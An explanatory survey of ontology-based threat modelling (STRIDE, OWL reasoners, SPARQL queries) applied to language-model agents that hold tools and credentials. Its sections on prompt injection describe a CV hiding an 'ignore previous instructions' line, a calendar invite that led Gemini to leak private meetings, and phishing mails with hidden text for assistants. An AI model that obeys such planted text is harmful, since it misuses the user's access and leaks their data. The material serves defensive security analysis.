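# Formal ontologies for threat modelling of language-model agents with tools and data access

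## What is a threat-modelling ontology, and why apply one to an agent?

Threat modelling means examining the design of a computer system and listing the ways an attacker could abuse it. Engineers usually do this in a meeting, with a diagram of the system and a checklist of known kinds of attack. A threat-modelling ontology puts the same knowledge into a form that software can process. It has a formal vocabulary for the parts of a system, the data that moves between them and the points where trust changes, and rules for determining which threats each arrangement of parts faces. An engineer describes a system in that vocabulary, and a program applies the rules to list the threats.

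The method was developed for ordinary software such as cloud services. Several research groups now apply it, or similar methods, to agents built on large language models. These agents read text written by strangers and are also authorized to send mail, change records and spend money.

### Agents, tools and credentials

A large language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' source code, contrasts agents with chat applications, which mostly produce text for a person to read. In an agent, the model's output feeds a loop and affects what the program does and reads next.

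*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from engineers at OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and four security companies, describes the loop. A user or another program sends the agent a request. The agent sends the model that request, along with its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the results of any earlier steps. The model replies with text that selects a tool. The agent calls the tool and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. This repeats until the model or the agent's own logic ends it. A tool's result is therefore in the same text as the user's request.

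A tool is a function or service the agent can call, such as a mail client or a database query. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its parameters. The model receives the description but not the tool's code, and outputs a tool name and arguments. The surrounding software then makes the call. The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a call, and it allows the list of available tools to change over time.

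Most useful tools need a credential, which is a token, key or password that lets them act with someone's authority. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that MCP relies mainly on OAuth. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users decide whether an app may see their calendar. Once the user agrees, the agent receives a token, and the calendar service treats requests that carry it as authorised by the user.

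In the draft standard, Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to any credential, so that nobody can prompt it to reveal one. This guards against theft, but not against a model that picks the wrong call, because the agent will still attach the valid credential to that call. With conventional software, an administrator can read the code to see which calls a program makes and permit only those, a principle known as least privilege. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, among other questions, how to apply that principle to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

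### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to instruct the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. The two overlap, but an attacker may use an injection to get the model to do something that no content policy forbids, such as forwarding a file.

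An attacker can type the instruction into the prompt (the direct form) or plant it in material that the agent will read later (the indirect form). *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, says the instruction can be planted in web pages, documents, emails, database entries, tool outputs and responses from third-party services. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

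The title of that article refers to an older attack, in which a website's database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can reliably prevent it by passing the text to the database in a way that stops it from being read as a command. No equivalent fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never go away as the database attack largely has, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can steer. His advice is to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the tools would allow. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also locate the danger in the surrounding system, since a string that is harmless in an isolated chatbot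 can be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

A case from January 2026 includes all of these pieces. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Miggo wrote a calendar invitation whose description contained instructions for Gemini, Google's assistant. Gemini followed them when the user asked an ordinary question about the day's meetings. It summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company set-ups, the attacker could read the new event. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or token, because the assistant used access it was supposed to have. The flaw no longer exists.

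Criminals have used prompt injection too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda reported in October 2026. The emails combined a conventional lure for the human reader with hidden text for the assistant that summarises the inbox. The hidden text could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda gave no figure for how widely the campaign had spread.

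### Threat modelling, data flow diagrams and STRIDE

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, describe the procedure Microsoft developed for its own products. Engineers break the system into parts, examine each part for each kind of threat, decide what to do about the threats, and repeat until they are comfortable with the threats that remain.

The parts come from a data flow diagram, which draws the system as processes, data stores, external entities and the flows between them. Microsoft's engineers added the trust boundary to these four standard elements. It is a line marking where the level of trust or privilege changes. Examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include the border between the public internet and a company's network, and the border between two programs on the same machine. When a call crosses a boundary, the system often needs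 to check who is calling and what that caller may do, and it may need to validate the data the call carries.

The kinds of threat come from STRIDE, an acronym for six categories:

- spoofing, or making a false claim of identity
- tampering, or changing data without authorisation
- repudiation, or doing something and then denying it
- information disclosure, or leaking data to people who should not have it
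- denial of service, or crashing or overloading a system
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

Not every category applies to every element. Hernan and colleagues pair them as follows.

| Element | What it stands for | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Process | A running program that receives, changes or passes on data | All six |
| Data store | Files, databases, caches | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
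| Data flow | Data on its way from one element to another | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| External entity | A person or system outside the designers' control | Spoofing, repudiation |

Much depends on where the boundaries go, and Hernan and colleagues concede that these are perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system, uses eight trust zones, including one for the user, one for the program that coordinates the work and one for the exchange with the language model. Its method treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. The Microsoft engineers, by contrast, would spend less effort on a flow inside a boundary but would still examine it, because the boundary may be in the wrong place. Their caution matters somewhat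 more with agents. The calendar invitation arrived by an ordinary route, and the harmful steps that followed ran between an assistant and a calendar whose connection there was good reason to trust.

The procedure cannot prove a design secure. Components that are each safe against spoofing may not be safe when combined, and Hernan and colleagues observe that threats often appear only then. Microsoft also warns that STRIDE is no substitute for thinking like an attacker and can miss important design flaws. An ontology built on these categories has both weaknesses.

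### What an ontology adds to a checklist

The table above is a checklist. An engineer who has drawn a process can look up the six threats to consider, but has to match threats to elements one element at a time. A taxonomy also groups related threats. Many published catalogues, for instance, list indirect prompt injection under prompt injection. Neither a checklist nor a taxonomy describes a particular system, so neither can show which of its entries apply to that system.

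An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with axioms from which software can derive further facts. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju, 2023) uses a university as an example. *Student* is a class, or set of things, *teaches* is a relation between two things, and Alex and Mary are individuals. Logicians sort an ontology's statements into two main groups. The TBox (T for "terminological") holds general axioms, such as "every undergraduate is a student". The ABox (A for "assertional") holds facts about particular individuals, such as "Alex is an undergraduate" and "Mary teaches Alex".

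*Knowledge representation and processing methods in Semantic Web* (2015) compares the TBox to the schema of a database and the ABox to its data. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a plain database returns what somebody has entered, while an ontology works with a reasoner, software that derives the facts that follow from the axioms and the stated facts. Given the two statements about undergraduates, the reasoner concludes that Alex is a student, although nobody entered that. If an axiom declares that *has classmate* runs in both directions, and somebody enters that Alex has a classmate called Sam, the reasoner adds that Sam has a classmate called Alex. A reasoner can also check whether a set of statements contradicts itself, so it will catch some mistakes in a description before anyone relies on it.

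In a threat-modelling ontology, the classes include process, data store and trust boundary, and the relations connect a flow to its source, its target and the boundaries it crosses. The TBox holds the rules about threats, which apply to any system, and the ABox holds the diagram of one system. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for a running agent. Its TBox holds reusable rules about what an action requires and changes, and its ABox holds verified facts about the current task.

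The ontological approach has two aims, which correspond closely to the benefits listed for the *Ontology-driven Threat Modelling (OdTM) framework*, an open project of the software-security foundation OWASP. The first is a vocabulary that different teams share. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), which describes a threat-modelling tool being developed with an industrial partner, lists company-specific terms and varied diagram styles among the project's obstacles. Agent code has a similar problem. One popular framework has developers describe an agent as the nodes and edges of a graph, another as a crew with tasks, and a security rule written for the first does not work for the second. If an ontology puts two mail tools with different names and parameters in the same class, *send message*, an expert can write one rule that covers both.

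The other aim is a list that software can recompute when the design changes. A list from a two-hour meeting starts to go out of date as soon as somebody adds a component, and adding a tool to an agent may take one line of configuration. With an ontology, the engineer states a few new facts and runs the reasoner again. Jedrzejewski and colleagues also want to regenerate threat models automatically, but with a language model. Because its output can vary between runs, they plan to check the quality of every result. A reasoner always derives the same consequences from the same statements, even when the statements are wrong. It cannot detect that a team has left a data store out of its description or misplaced a trust boundary.

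The word "ontology" covers two kinds of model here. In the strict sense, it means a model in a logical language, usually OWL (the Web Ontology Language), whose mathematical definition determines exactly which conclusions follow from which statements. More loosely, it means a typed graph, a network in which every node and connection has a type with a fixed meaning, and which people search with queries. Wang and colleagues build a typed graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools (which they call capabilities), memories and control policies such as human approval. Its connections record which components belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow. A query returns the places where a pattern occurs in the graph, and somebody has to write each query. An OWL reasoner instead applies all the axioms together, but Singh and colleagues report that reasoners still scale poorly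 on large and expressive ontologies.

### The running example: an office assistant

Suppose a company gives each member of its sales staff an office assistant, an agent that handles requests such as "answer this morning's questions about deliveries". The assistant has four tools, which let it read the employee's mail, send mail, fetch web pages and query the company's customer records. It also has a notes memory, a file where it saves useful information to reread in later sessions. The two mail tools share an OAuth token for the employee's mailbox. The query tool uses a database password that lets it read customer records but not change them. The web tool needs no credential because the assistant visits only public sites.

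## How does a reasoner turn a diagram into a list of threats?

The derivation is easier to follow for conventional software, where the code fixes what each part can do, than for an agent. OWASP's OdTM framework is a good first example because its axioms are public and short enough to work through by hand. The framework is built on a general OWL ontology, the base threat model, which security experts extend with the components and threats of one field, such as cloud computing. An architect then draws a data flow diagram, and a program translates it into ABox facts for the reasoner.

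### The diagram as a set of facts

Brazhuk defines a vocabulary for describing diagrams in *Security patterns based approach to automatically select mitigations in ontology-driven threat modelling*. Anything that can appear on a diagram is a *Stencil*. The components (processes, data stores and external entities) are *Targets*, and a *DataFlow* runs from one target to another. A trust boundary is either a line that flows can cross or a box with components inside it. The relations *hasSource* and *hasTarget* connect a flow to its two ends, *crosses* connects it to a boundary line, and *includes* connects a box to its contents. Each relation has an inverse, such as the one that connects a process to a flow that starts there.

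In the paper's example, a flow runs from process pr1 to process pr2. The flow crosses a boundary line, and pr1 sits inside a box. The drawing becomes nine facts, and the reasoner infers more from the class hierarchy and the inverse relations.

| Facts from the drawing | Facts the reasoner adds |
|---|---|
| pr1 is a process; pr2 is a process | Both are also Targets and Stencils |
| flow is a data flow; hasSource(flow, pr1) | isSourceOf(pr1, flow) |
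| hasTarget(flow, pr2) | isTargetOf(pr2, flow) |
| line is a boundary line; crosses(flow, line) | divides(line, flow) |
| box is a boundary box; includes(box, pr1) | isIncluded(pr1, box) |

These additions let experts write rules that start from either the flow ("a flow whose target is a database") or the component ("a process that is the target of an HTTP flow"). Both rules work on the same drawing because the reasoner infers whichever direction the drawing leaves out.

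### From a flow to a threat

Brazhuk attaches threats to flows, on the ground that most attacks come over a network. A threat rule begins with a template, which is a class of flows that share a shape:

Template1 ≡ DataFlow ⊓ ∃hasSource.Process ⊓ ∃hasTarget.Process ⊓ ∃crosses.TrustLineBoundary

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃hasSource.Process means "has at least one source that is a process". Template1 is therefore the class of data flows that run from a process to a process across a boundary line. The sign ≡ makes this a definition, so a flow belongs to the class if and only if it meets the conditions, and the reasoner can classify a flow that nobody has labelled.

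Another axiom ties a threat to the template. Brazhuk and Olizarovich, in *Framework for ontology-driven threat modelling of modern computer systems*, write it like this:

Template1 ⊑ ∃isAffectedBy.{threat1}

Here ⊑ means "is a subclass of", and the braces denote a set whose only member is the individual threat1. Given the two-process diagram, the reasoner derives the result as follows.

1. The drawing states that flow is a data flow.
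2. The source of flow is pr1, and pr1 is a process.
3. The target of flow is pr2, and pr2 is a process.
4. The flow crosses line, and line is a boundary line.
5. The flow meets all four conditions, so it belongs to Template1.
6. Everything in Template1 has an *isAffectedBy* relation to some member of {threat1}. That set has one member, so isAffectedBy(flow, threat1) follows.
7. The relation *affects* is the inverse of *isAffectedBy*, so affects(threat1, flow) follows too.

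The braces in step 6 make the axiom refer to a specific threat. If it referred to the class of threats in general, the reasoner could conclude only that some threat affects the flow, and the analyst would not know which one to look up.

The reasoner derives defences in the same way. A security pattern is an expert's description of a recurring security problem and a proven solution to it. If an axiom places Template1 under ∃isProtectedBy.{pattern1}, the reasoner derives isProtectedBy(flow, pattern1) for every flow that matches Template1. The relation's name is misleading, because the reasoner derives it whether or not anybody has built the defence, so the result is a recommendation.

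Brazhuk also offers looser ways to connect defences with threats. An expert can state that a defence pattern mitigates a particular threat, so an analyst who finds the threat also finds the pattern. The expert can also label threats with STRIDE categories and patterns with security objectives such as availability. Brazhuk and Olizarovich note that STRIDE describes what an attacker wants to do, while security objectives describe what the owner wants to preserve.

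The method was tried on a small cloud system in which a remote user connects to a cloud application, which contacts an external DNS service (DNS looks up internet addresses). The reasoner combines nine facts describing the diagram with a catalogue of cloud threats, and derives 13 threats for the flow from the user and seven for the flow to the DNS service. Both lists include the use of an unencrypted flow, although none of the nine facts concerns encryption. Each entry is therefore a possible flaw for the team to check.

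Microsoft's own threat-modelling tool, loaded with the same catalogue, also listed 20 threats for a diagram of this kind. On a small example, the ontology finds no more than a simpler rule engine does. Its advantage is in organising a large body of rules. Brazhuk and Olizarovich found that Microsoft's tool allows only two levels of component, a general type and its variants, whereas an ontology can have as many levels as the experts need. In the cloud model, a container is a kind of cloud application, and a cloud application is a kind of process. A rule for processes therefore covers containers as well, and an expert can add rules for containers alone. Negation is easier in Microsoft's rule language, where rules containing "not" behave as an engineer would expect. Brazhuk and Olizarovich expected negation to cause problems in OWL.

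### If-then rules

OdTM's rules are class definitions, whereas *ThreMA* (De Rosa, Maunero and colleagues, 2022) uses if-then rules and applies them to an organisation's whole computing infrastructure. Its ontology, also in OWL, has three parts. The first describes the infrastructure: networks, hardware, software, stored information, outside suppliers, and security mechanisms such as encryption. The second describes the data flows, each with a source, a destination and any trust boundary it crosses. The third is a catalogue of threats from the public collection CAPEC, grouped into twelve categories, with countermeasures and STRIDE labels.

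The rules that connect these parts are in SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language. An SWRL rule states that if certain conditions hold, something else holds too, with variables standing for the things involved. In simplified notation, one of ThreMA's rules is:

Asset(x) ∧ isProtectedBy(x, m) ∧ AuthenticationMethod(m) ⇒ authentication threats apply to x

Under one rule, any asset behind a login system faces attacks on login systems. Under another, a component that receives a flow across a trust boundary faces authentication attacks and abuse of privileges. This second rule is close to Template1, except that the threat belongs to the receiving component instead of the flow.

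Rules can also identify settings that are dangerous only in combination. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Security Risk Identification for Container Deployments* (Landeck, Balta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from industrial software. A container is a packaged program that normally runs in isolation from the rest of the machine. One setting lets a container see all the processes on its host, and an additional privilege lets it trace what a process is doing. Operators often grant both so that the container can monitor other applications. Together they let an attacker escape the container by injecting code into a process outside it. One aim of the paper's OWL 2 ontology is to find risks from such combinations.

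Unusually, security mechanisms never remove threats in ThreMA. Adding a login system to a server makes the list of threats longer. In the case study, a PC with an authentication mechanism and a storage device with encryption each gain a further category of threats because of those protections. De Rosa and colleagues designed it this way because attackers often get in through a security measure that somebody has misused or implemented badly. They wanted analysts to see the full set of issues and judge whether the defences work.

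The ontology links each mechanism to the STRIDE categories it mitigates and each threat to its own category, so an analyst can see which threats on a server have some defence against them. The match is coarse, because a mechanism linked to spoofing is listed as a defence against every spoofing threat on that server, including any it does not stop.

### Why new facts never shorten the list

Even if De Rosa and colleagues had wanted defences to cancel threats, OWL would have made this difficult, because its inference is monotonic. Adding facts can produce new conclusions but cannot remove old ones. SWRL rules are also monotonic.

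In logic, an ontology's models are the possible situations in which all its statements are true. An answer to a query is certain only if it holds in every model, a standard definition that *Actions over Core-closed Knowledge Bases* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2022) also uses. Adding a fact can rule out models but can't create new ones, so every answer that was certain before remains certain.

Suppose the architect of the two-process system encrypts the flow and records that it is encrypted. The flow still runs between two processes and crosses the line, so it still belongs to Template1, and threat1 still affects it. If an axiom were added that threat1 never affects an encrypted flow, the reasoner would derive both that threat1 affects the flow and that it does not, and would report a contradiction.

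To shorten the list, someone has to change what the ontology already contains. The architect can delete a flow from the design, or the experts can rewrite the template to match only unencrypted flows. The second option creates another problem, because the template then has to test for the absence of encryption.

### Missing facts

OWL follows the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the knowledge base is unknown, not false. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) isolates the effect of this assumption in a set of reasoning problems for language models. One problem, about a cloud deployment, has three versions that share the same facts, rule and question and differ only in how they treat missing facts. In the open-world version, the right answer is "unknown", because the fact in question is neither stated nor derivable from the rule. A missing fact is false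 under the closed-world assumption, and under a locally closed one it is false only for relations that the problem declares complete.

Brazhuk (2023), in *A set of semantic data flow diagrams and its security analysis*, shows how the open-world convention defeats an ordinary security check. Browsers fetch web pages over HTTP, or over its encrypted version, HTTPS. An engineer wants to find servers that accept HTTP connections and offer no HTTPS alternative. The natural way to define this class in OWL is:

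(isTargetOf some HTTPFlow) and (not (isTargetOf some HTTPSFlow))

A server for which the diagram shows one HTTP flow and no HTTPS flow meets the first condition. For the second, the reasoner would have to prove that no HTTPS flow reaches the server, which it cannot do because the ontology allows for flows that the diagram omits. Some models of the ontology include such a flow, so the server does not belong to the class in every model, and the reasoner returns nothing. An empty result therefore does not mean that every server is safe.

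One remedy is to add the missing facts to the ontology. If it includes statements that flow0 is the only flow into the server and is not an HTTPS flow, the reasoner can complete the proof. But the program that translates the diagram would have to generate such statements for every component, and replace them whenever the diagram changed.

Brazhuk instead divides the work between two tools. The OWL reasoner runs first, and the program saves everything it derives, together with the stated facts, as an RDF graph. RDF is a format that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A query in SPARQL, the standard query language for such graphs, then does the subtraction:

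SELECT ?server WHERE { ?server rdf:type :HTTPServer . MINUS { ?server rdf:type :HTTPSServer } }

This query finds everything labelled as an HTTP server and removes anything also labelled as an HTTPS server. It works because a SPARQL query matches only what is in the graph, so a server without an HTTPS label counts as not being an HTTPS server. The reasoner has to run first so that the facts it infers are in the graph. In one of Brazhuk's diagrams, a web server starts with five stated facts about its classes and connections. After reasoning it has 29, including generic threats from all six STRIDE categories, and a query can use any of them.

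Results of this kind can disappear when somebody adds to the record. Once an HTTPS connection is recorded, the server drops off the list, whereas the reasoner alone could never remove a result this way. However, the answer depends on a complete record. If a server accepts HTTPS but the diagram omits it, the query reports a weakness that isn't there.

Neither convention suits a system that a team has described only in part. Cauli and colleagues study the configuration files that Amazon Web Services customers write to set up storage, databases and other resources. A file describes its own resources completely but may refer to others whose settings it does not contain. Cauli and colleagues use *core-closed* knowledge bases, which treat a missing fact as false if it concerns the described resources (the core) and as unknown otherwise.

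They pair this with MUST queries, which return what holds in every model, and MAY queries, which return what holds in at least one. The two give different results in a search for servers with no HTTPS flow when no such flow is on record.

| Convention | Is the server without HTTPS? | Does the server appear in the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Open world (OWL) | Unknown | No |
| Closed world (SPARQL with MINUS) | Yes | Yes |
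| Core-closed, server inside the core | Yes | Yes |
| Core-closed, server outside the core | Unknown | Only with a MAY query |

The last row is the useful one for a security review. A MAY query finds a server that could be exposed, and a MUST query distinguishes it from servers that are certainly exposed.

The design was also meant to make reasoning faster. Cauli and colleagues had earlier encoded the same kind of file in a more expressive logic and simulated closed-world reasoning inside it, but found this too inefficient at the scale of cloud systems. The core-closed version is less expressive, but it lowers the worst-case complexity of answering a query from NEXPTIME, a class that includes problems no algorithm can solve in less than exponential time, to NP.

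The 2022 paper then adds operations that create, modify or delete resources. Its procedures can check in advance whether any parameters would make an operation break a security requirement. They can also search for a sequence of operations after which the requirement holds. Because an operation can delete facts as well as add them, it can remove an existing threat.

### What the tests on real systems measured

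Brazhuk needed many diagrams of real systems to test the combination of OWL and SPARQL, and used Docker Compose files as the source. A Docker Compose file lists the containers that make up an application, the ports they open and the folders they use. Brazhuk collected 180 of these files, about 30 per cent from companies' repositories and the rest from public ones.

A program translated each file using a dictionary that Brazhuk had compiled by hand. According to the dictionary, a container built from the "mongo" image is a database, and port 80 carries HTTP. The program turned each open port into a flow from an outside user. It added a flow between two containers only where the file declared that one depended on or was linked to the other.

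Some of the SPARQL queries searched for configurations that are risky in themselves. They found HTTP flows with no HTTPS alternative in 122 of the 180 diagrams, and databases that outsiders could reach over the network in 56. In 12, a container had read and write access to the Docker socket, which administrators use to control all the containers on a machine. Brazhuk had no independent list of weaknesses to compare these results with, so the study does not show how many of the configurations found were real problems or how many problems the queries missed.

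The study measured how well the queries recognised types of application. An outside expert in cloud computing sorted the diagrams into categories such as web applications and data-processing systems, leaving about 37 per cent unclassified. Brazhuk then compared the queries' results with the expert's, using precision (the share of a query's matches that the expert agreed with) and recall (the share of the expert's cases that the query found).

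| Type of application | Expert's count | Found by query | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application, simple or composite | 89 | 63 | 61 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Composite web application | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Data collection | 12 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Data visualisation | 19 | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Complex data processing | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The queries' matches were almost always correct, but the queries missed between 29 and 58 per cent of the cases. Several categories are small, and the best recall is based on only seven diagrams.

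Brazhuk gives two causes for the misses. Docker Compose files need not declare every connection between containers, so the diagrams lacked some of the flows that the queries relied on. The dictionary also lacked some components that the expert recognised. Both times the inference worked correctly on an incomplete description, so a more powerful reasoner would have missed the same cases. Brazhuk reports that adding knowledge to the dictionary cut the number of misses significantly.

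The comparison may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The expert worked mainly from the translated diagrams, whose labels came from the same dictionary, and checked only a few of the original files. If the translation dropped a component, the expert may have missed it too.

These figures do not directly measure whether the right threats are listed. A query can correctly identify a web application even when the threats that experts have attached to web applications are irrelevant to it or omit the one that matters. The misses are the more worrying part of the result. If the threats for web applications depend on first recognising a web application, one that the query misses is assigned none of them, and nothing in the output shows the analyst that they are missing.

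A later experiment came closer to testing the threats themselves. In *Ontological analysis in the problems of container applications threat modelling*, Brazhuk and Olizarovich (2023) enlarged the collection to 200 diagrams and wrote a set of threats specific to container applications. This set covered at least as much as the common approach on 95 per cent of the diagrams. The experiment compared two ways of generating threats, so it does not establish how many of the threats were genuine. In *Automatic analysis of containerized application deployment models*, Brazhuk returns to recognising the structure of applications and attributes the field's low maturity to a lack of experiments and machine-readable data.

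### Too much detail, or too little

Building a diagram automatically is difficult partly because the data can be incomplete or at the wrong level of detail. For example, a threat model needs to show that a control room sends commands to a pump, but a network recording contains every message the control room sent. *Automating threat modeling using an ontology framework* (Välja, Heiding and colleagues, 2020) uses an ontology to prepare such data before threat analysis begins. The ontology is a typed graph in a database, with queries and Python functions instead of an OWL reasoner.

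At a water utility, a recording of traffic between the control system and its field devices contained 25,739,461 packet exchanges. The software ignored the time and content of each packet and grouped the packets by sender, receiver and protocol. That left 102 data flows, few enough for an engineer to read through. On a military training network, the same step reduced 284,237 flows to 111.

Names need similar treatment. One scanner may report "Windows Server 2003 Standard Edition" and another "Windows Server 2003 SE", and without a shared vocabulary the model will list one operating system as two. When Välja and colleagues merged such variants in a laboratory that imitates an industrial control system, the number of distinct operating-system names fell from 38 to 33. The ontology also supplied types, such as client or server, that the scanners had not, which reduced the number of software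 entries without a type from 1,442 to 585. A further 440 entries were internal parts of operating systems, which the model could leave out.

Välja and colleagues judged their own results satisfactory, but they did not test whether the threat models built on this data were more accurate. Grouping also discards information that a threat rule might need. At the water utility, some packets read values from the controllers' memory and others wrote new ones. Once the software has merged them into a single flow, no rule can distinguish a connection that only monitors a pump from one that can change its settings. The experts who write the rules therefore have to decide which differences to keep before the software groups the data. If a diagram has too little detail, the ontology can sometimes supply a missing type, but not an event that nobody recorded.

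### What to do with a thousand threats

Even a well-prepared diagram can produce an unwieldy list of threats. De Rosa and colleagues tested ThreMA on infrastructure from the Italian public sector. In the one case they describe in detail, they entered about 100 instances by hand, each representing a component, and the reasoner derived more than 1,000 threats.

The total is so high because the rules assign whole categories of threats at a time. Every hardware device receives all the threats in the hardware and hardware-input categories. If a flow reaches it across a trust boundary, it also receives those in two more categories. Ten similar machines in similar positions would therefore have nearly identical lists. The total depends mostly on the size of the catalogue and the number of components, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the system is. De Rosa and colleagues don't report how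 many of the threats an experienced analyst would have kept.

An analyst would do better to query the output like a database than to read it from top to bottom. Each threat is linked to a component, a STRIDE category and possible countermeasures, so a query can return only the tampering threats to storage devices, for instance, or group the threats that share a remedy. One decision about how all the servers authenticate their users may address dozens of threats. De Rosa and colleagues suggest using the results to revise the architecture before anyone builds it or, if the system is already in operation, to choose targets for penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the owner's permission.

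A query could also hide threats against which a component already has some defence, much as Brazhuk's MINUS query removes servers that offer HTTPS. The analyst would start with a shorter list, and the full list would remain in the graph. The shorter list would be unsafe as a final answer because the STRIDE links are coarse. For example, the query would hide a server's spoofing threats because it has a login system, even if that system were badly configured and the threats needed examining.

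Landeck and colleagues add rules that calculate a risk level for each attack scenario from the container's configuration and assumptions about where it runs. These levels indicate how serious each threat is, which sorting and filtering do not. In a case study of a large industrial software platform, they analysed more than 80 configuration files and held more than 40 discussions with security experts, developers and operators. They conclude that the calculation is automatic and reproducible from configuration file to risk level. However, if the experts misjudge how likely or harmful an attack is, the software will repeat the mistake for every system it assesses.

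## What must the vocabulary contain when an agent holds tools and credentials?

An architect could draw the office assistant as a single process in a data flow diagram, with flows to the employee, the mailbox, the web and the customer database. The rules for ordinary software would then apply unchanged, and the reasoner would attach all six STRIDE threats to the assistant.

A mail-sorting script with fixed rules could have much the same diagram. The diagram doesn't show that text from strangers goes into the model that picks the recipients of outgoing mail, that a notes file carries text from one session into the next, that two tools share a token, or that messages go out without anyone's approval. If the company added an approval step, the diagram and the list of threats would stay the same. Experts who want to write rules about these things need classes for what is inside the process.

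### The parts of an agent

Published models divide agents into similar parts. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) lists the model, memory, tools, guardrails and the design patterns that structure the agent's reasoning. In *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, the components that persist between tasks include the model, memory, a knowledge base and the user's credentials. For threat modelling, a part deserves its own class if an attacker can reach it or a defence can attach to it. A design pattern is an arrangement of the other parts, so relations between those parts express it better than a class does.

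| Class | What it stands for | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The program that runs the loop between model and tools | The assistant itself |
| Prompt | Standing instructions and the user's request | The company's instructions; "answer this morning's questions about deliveries" |
| Model | The language model that selects the next action | One model |
| Tool | A function or service the agent can call | Read mail, send mail, fetch web pages, query customer records |
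| Memory | Text the agent saves and rereads | The notes file |
| Guard | A check on an action, such as human approval | None |
| Credential | A token, key or password that a tool acts with | The mailbox token and the database password |

The vocabulary keeps the classes of an ordinary data flow diagram. Customers who write in are external entities, and the mailbox and the customer database are data stores.

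Six relations connect the parts. An agent *may call* a tool, *reads* and *writes* memory, and *hands over to* another agent. A call *is guarded by* a check, and a tool *acts with* a credential. The first relation is *may call* because the model chooses its calls at run time, so the architect can state only which calls the design permits.

In OWL 2, an expert can chain relations so that the reasoner works out how far an agent's authority extends:

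mayCall ∘ actsWith ⊑ canUse

handsOverTo ∘ canUse ⊑ canUse

The sign ∘ means "followed by". Under the first axiom, an agent that may call a tool can use whatever credential the tool acts with, so the reasoner derives that the assistant can use the mailbox token. The second axiom covers an agent that has no such tool but hands work over to one that does. It assumes the worst case, since the second agent may refuse a bad request, but an attacker who controls the first agent's messages can at least try to steer the second.

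Guards are harder to express because each involves an agent, a tool and a check, while an OWL relation connects only two things. For example, a company might want approval when the assistant sends mail but not when a reminder service uses the same tool. The data flow vocabulary already treats a flow as an individual with a source and a target. Treating each permitted call the same way solves the problem, because the call can then have a caller, a target and a guard. Under the open-world assumption, someone must still state that a call has no guard, or use a SPARQL query to find unguarded calls.

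Tools also need attributes, because a tool that reads the weather and one that opens a door should not trigger the same rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an access-control system that gives each tool five labels. One records whether the tool works on the local machine, an outside service or a physical device, and another records the type of operation. The other three concern sensitivity, privacy and integrity. A language model assigns the labels from the tool's description, so a supplier might get a dangerous tool labelled harmless by writing a misleading description.

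### The agent dependency graph

Wang and colleagues give most of these classes an exact definition in their agent dependency graph, which their software extracts from source code. It is a typed graph, not an OWL ontology. Its nodes come from six types that do not overlap:

V = A ⊎ I ⊎ M ⊎ C ⊎ S ⊎ G

The sign ⊎ denotes the union of sets that have no members in common. Wang and colleagues illustrate the types with a small program in which one agent does research and another sends mail.

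| Symbol | Node type | In the example program |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agents | ResearchAgent, OpsAgent |
| I | Prompts | Each agent's instructions |
| M | Models | GPT-4o |
| C | Tools ("capabilities") | WebSearch, SendEmail |
| S | Memory states | ResearchMem, a stored session |
| G | Guards ("control policies") | An approval policy |

The dependency graph of a program P consists of three graphs that share these nodes but have different edges:

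ADG(P) = ⟨ACDG(P), ACFG(P), ADFG(P)⟩

ACDG is the component graph, which records what belongs with what. Its edges have no direction:

E_acdg ⊆ {{a, x} : a ∈ A, x ∈ I ∪ M ∪ C ∪ S} ∪ {{g, x} : g ∈ G, x ∈ A ∪ C} ∪ {{a₁, a₂} : a₁, a₂ ∈ A}

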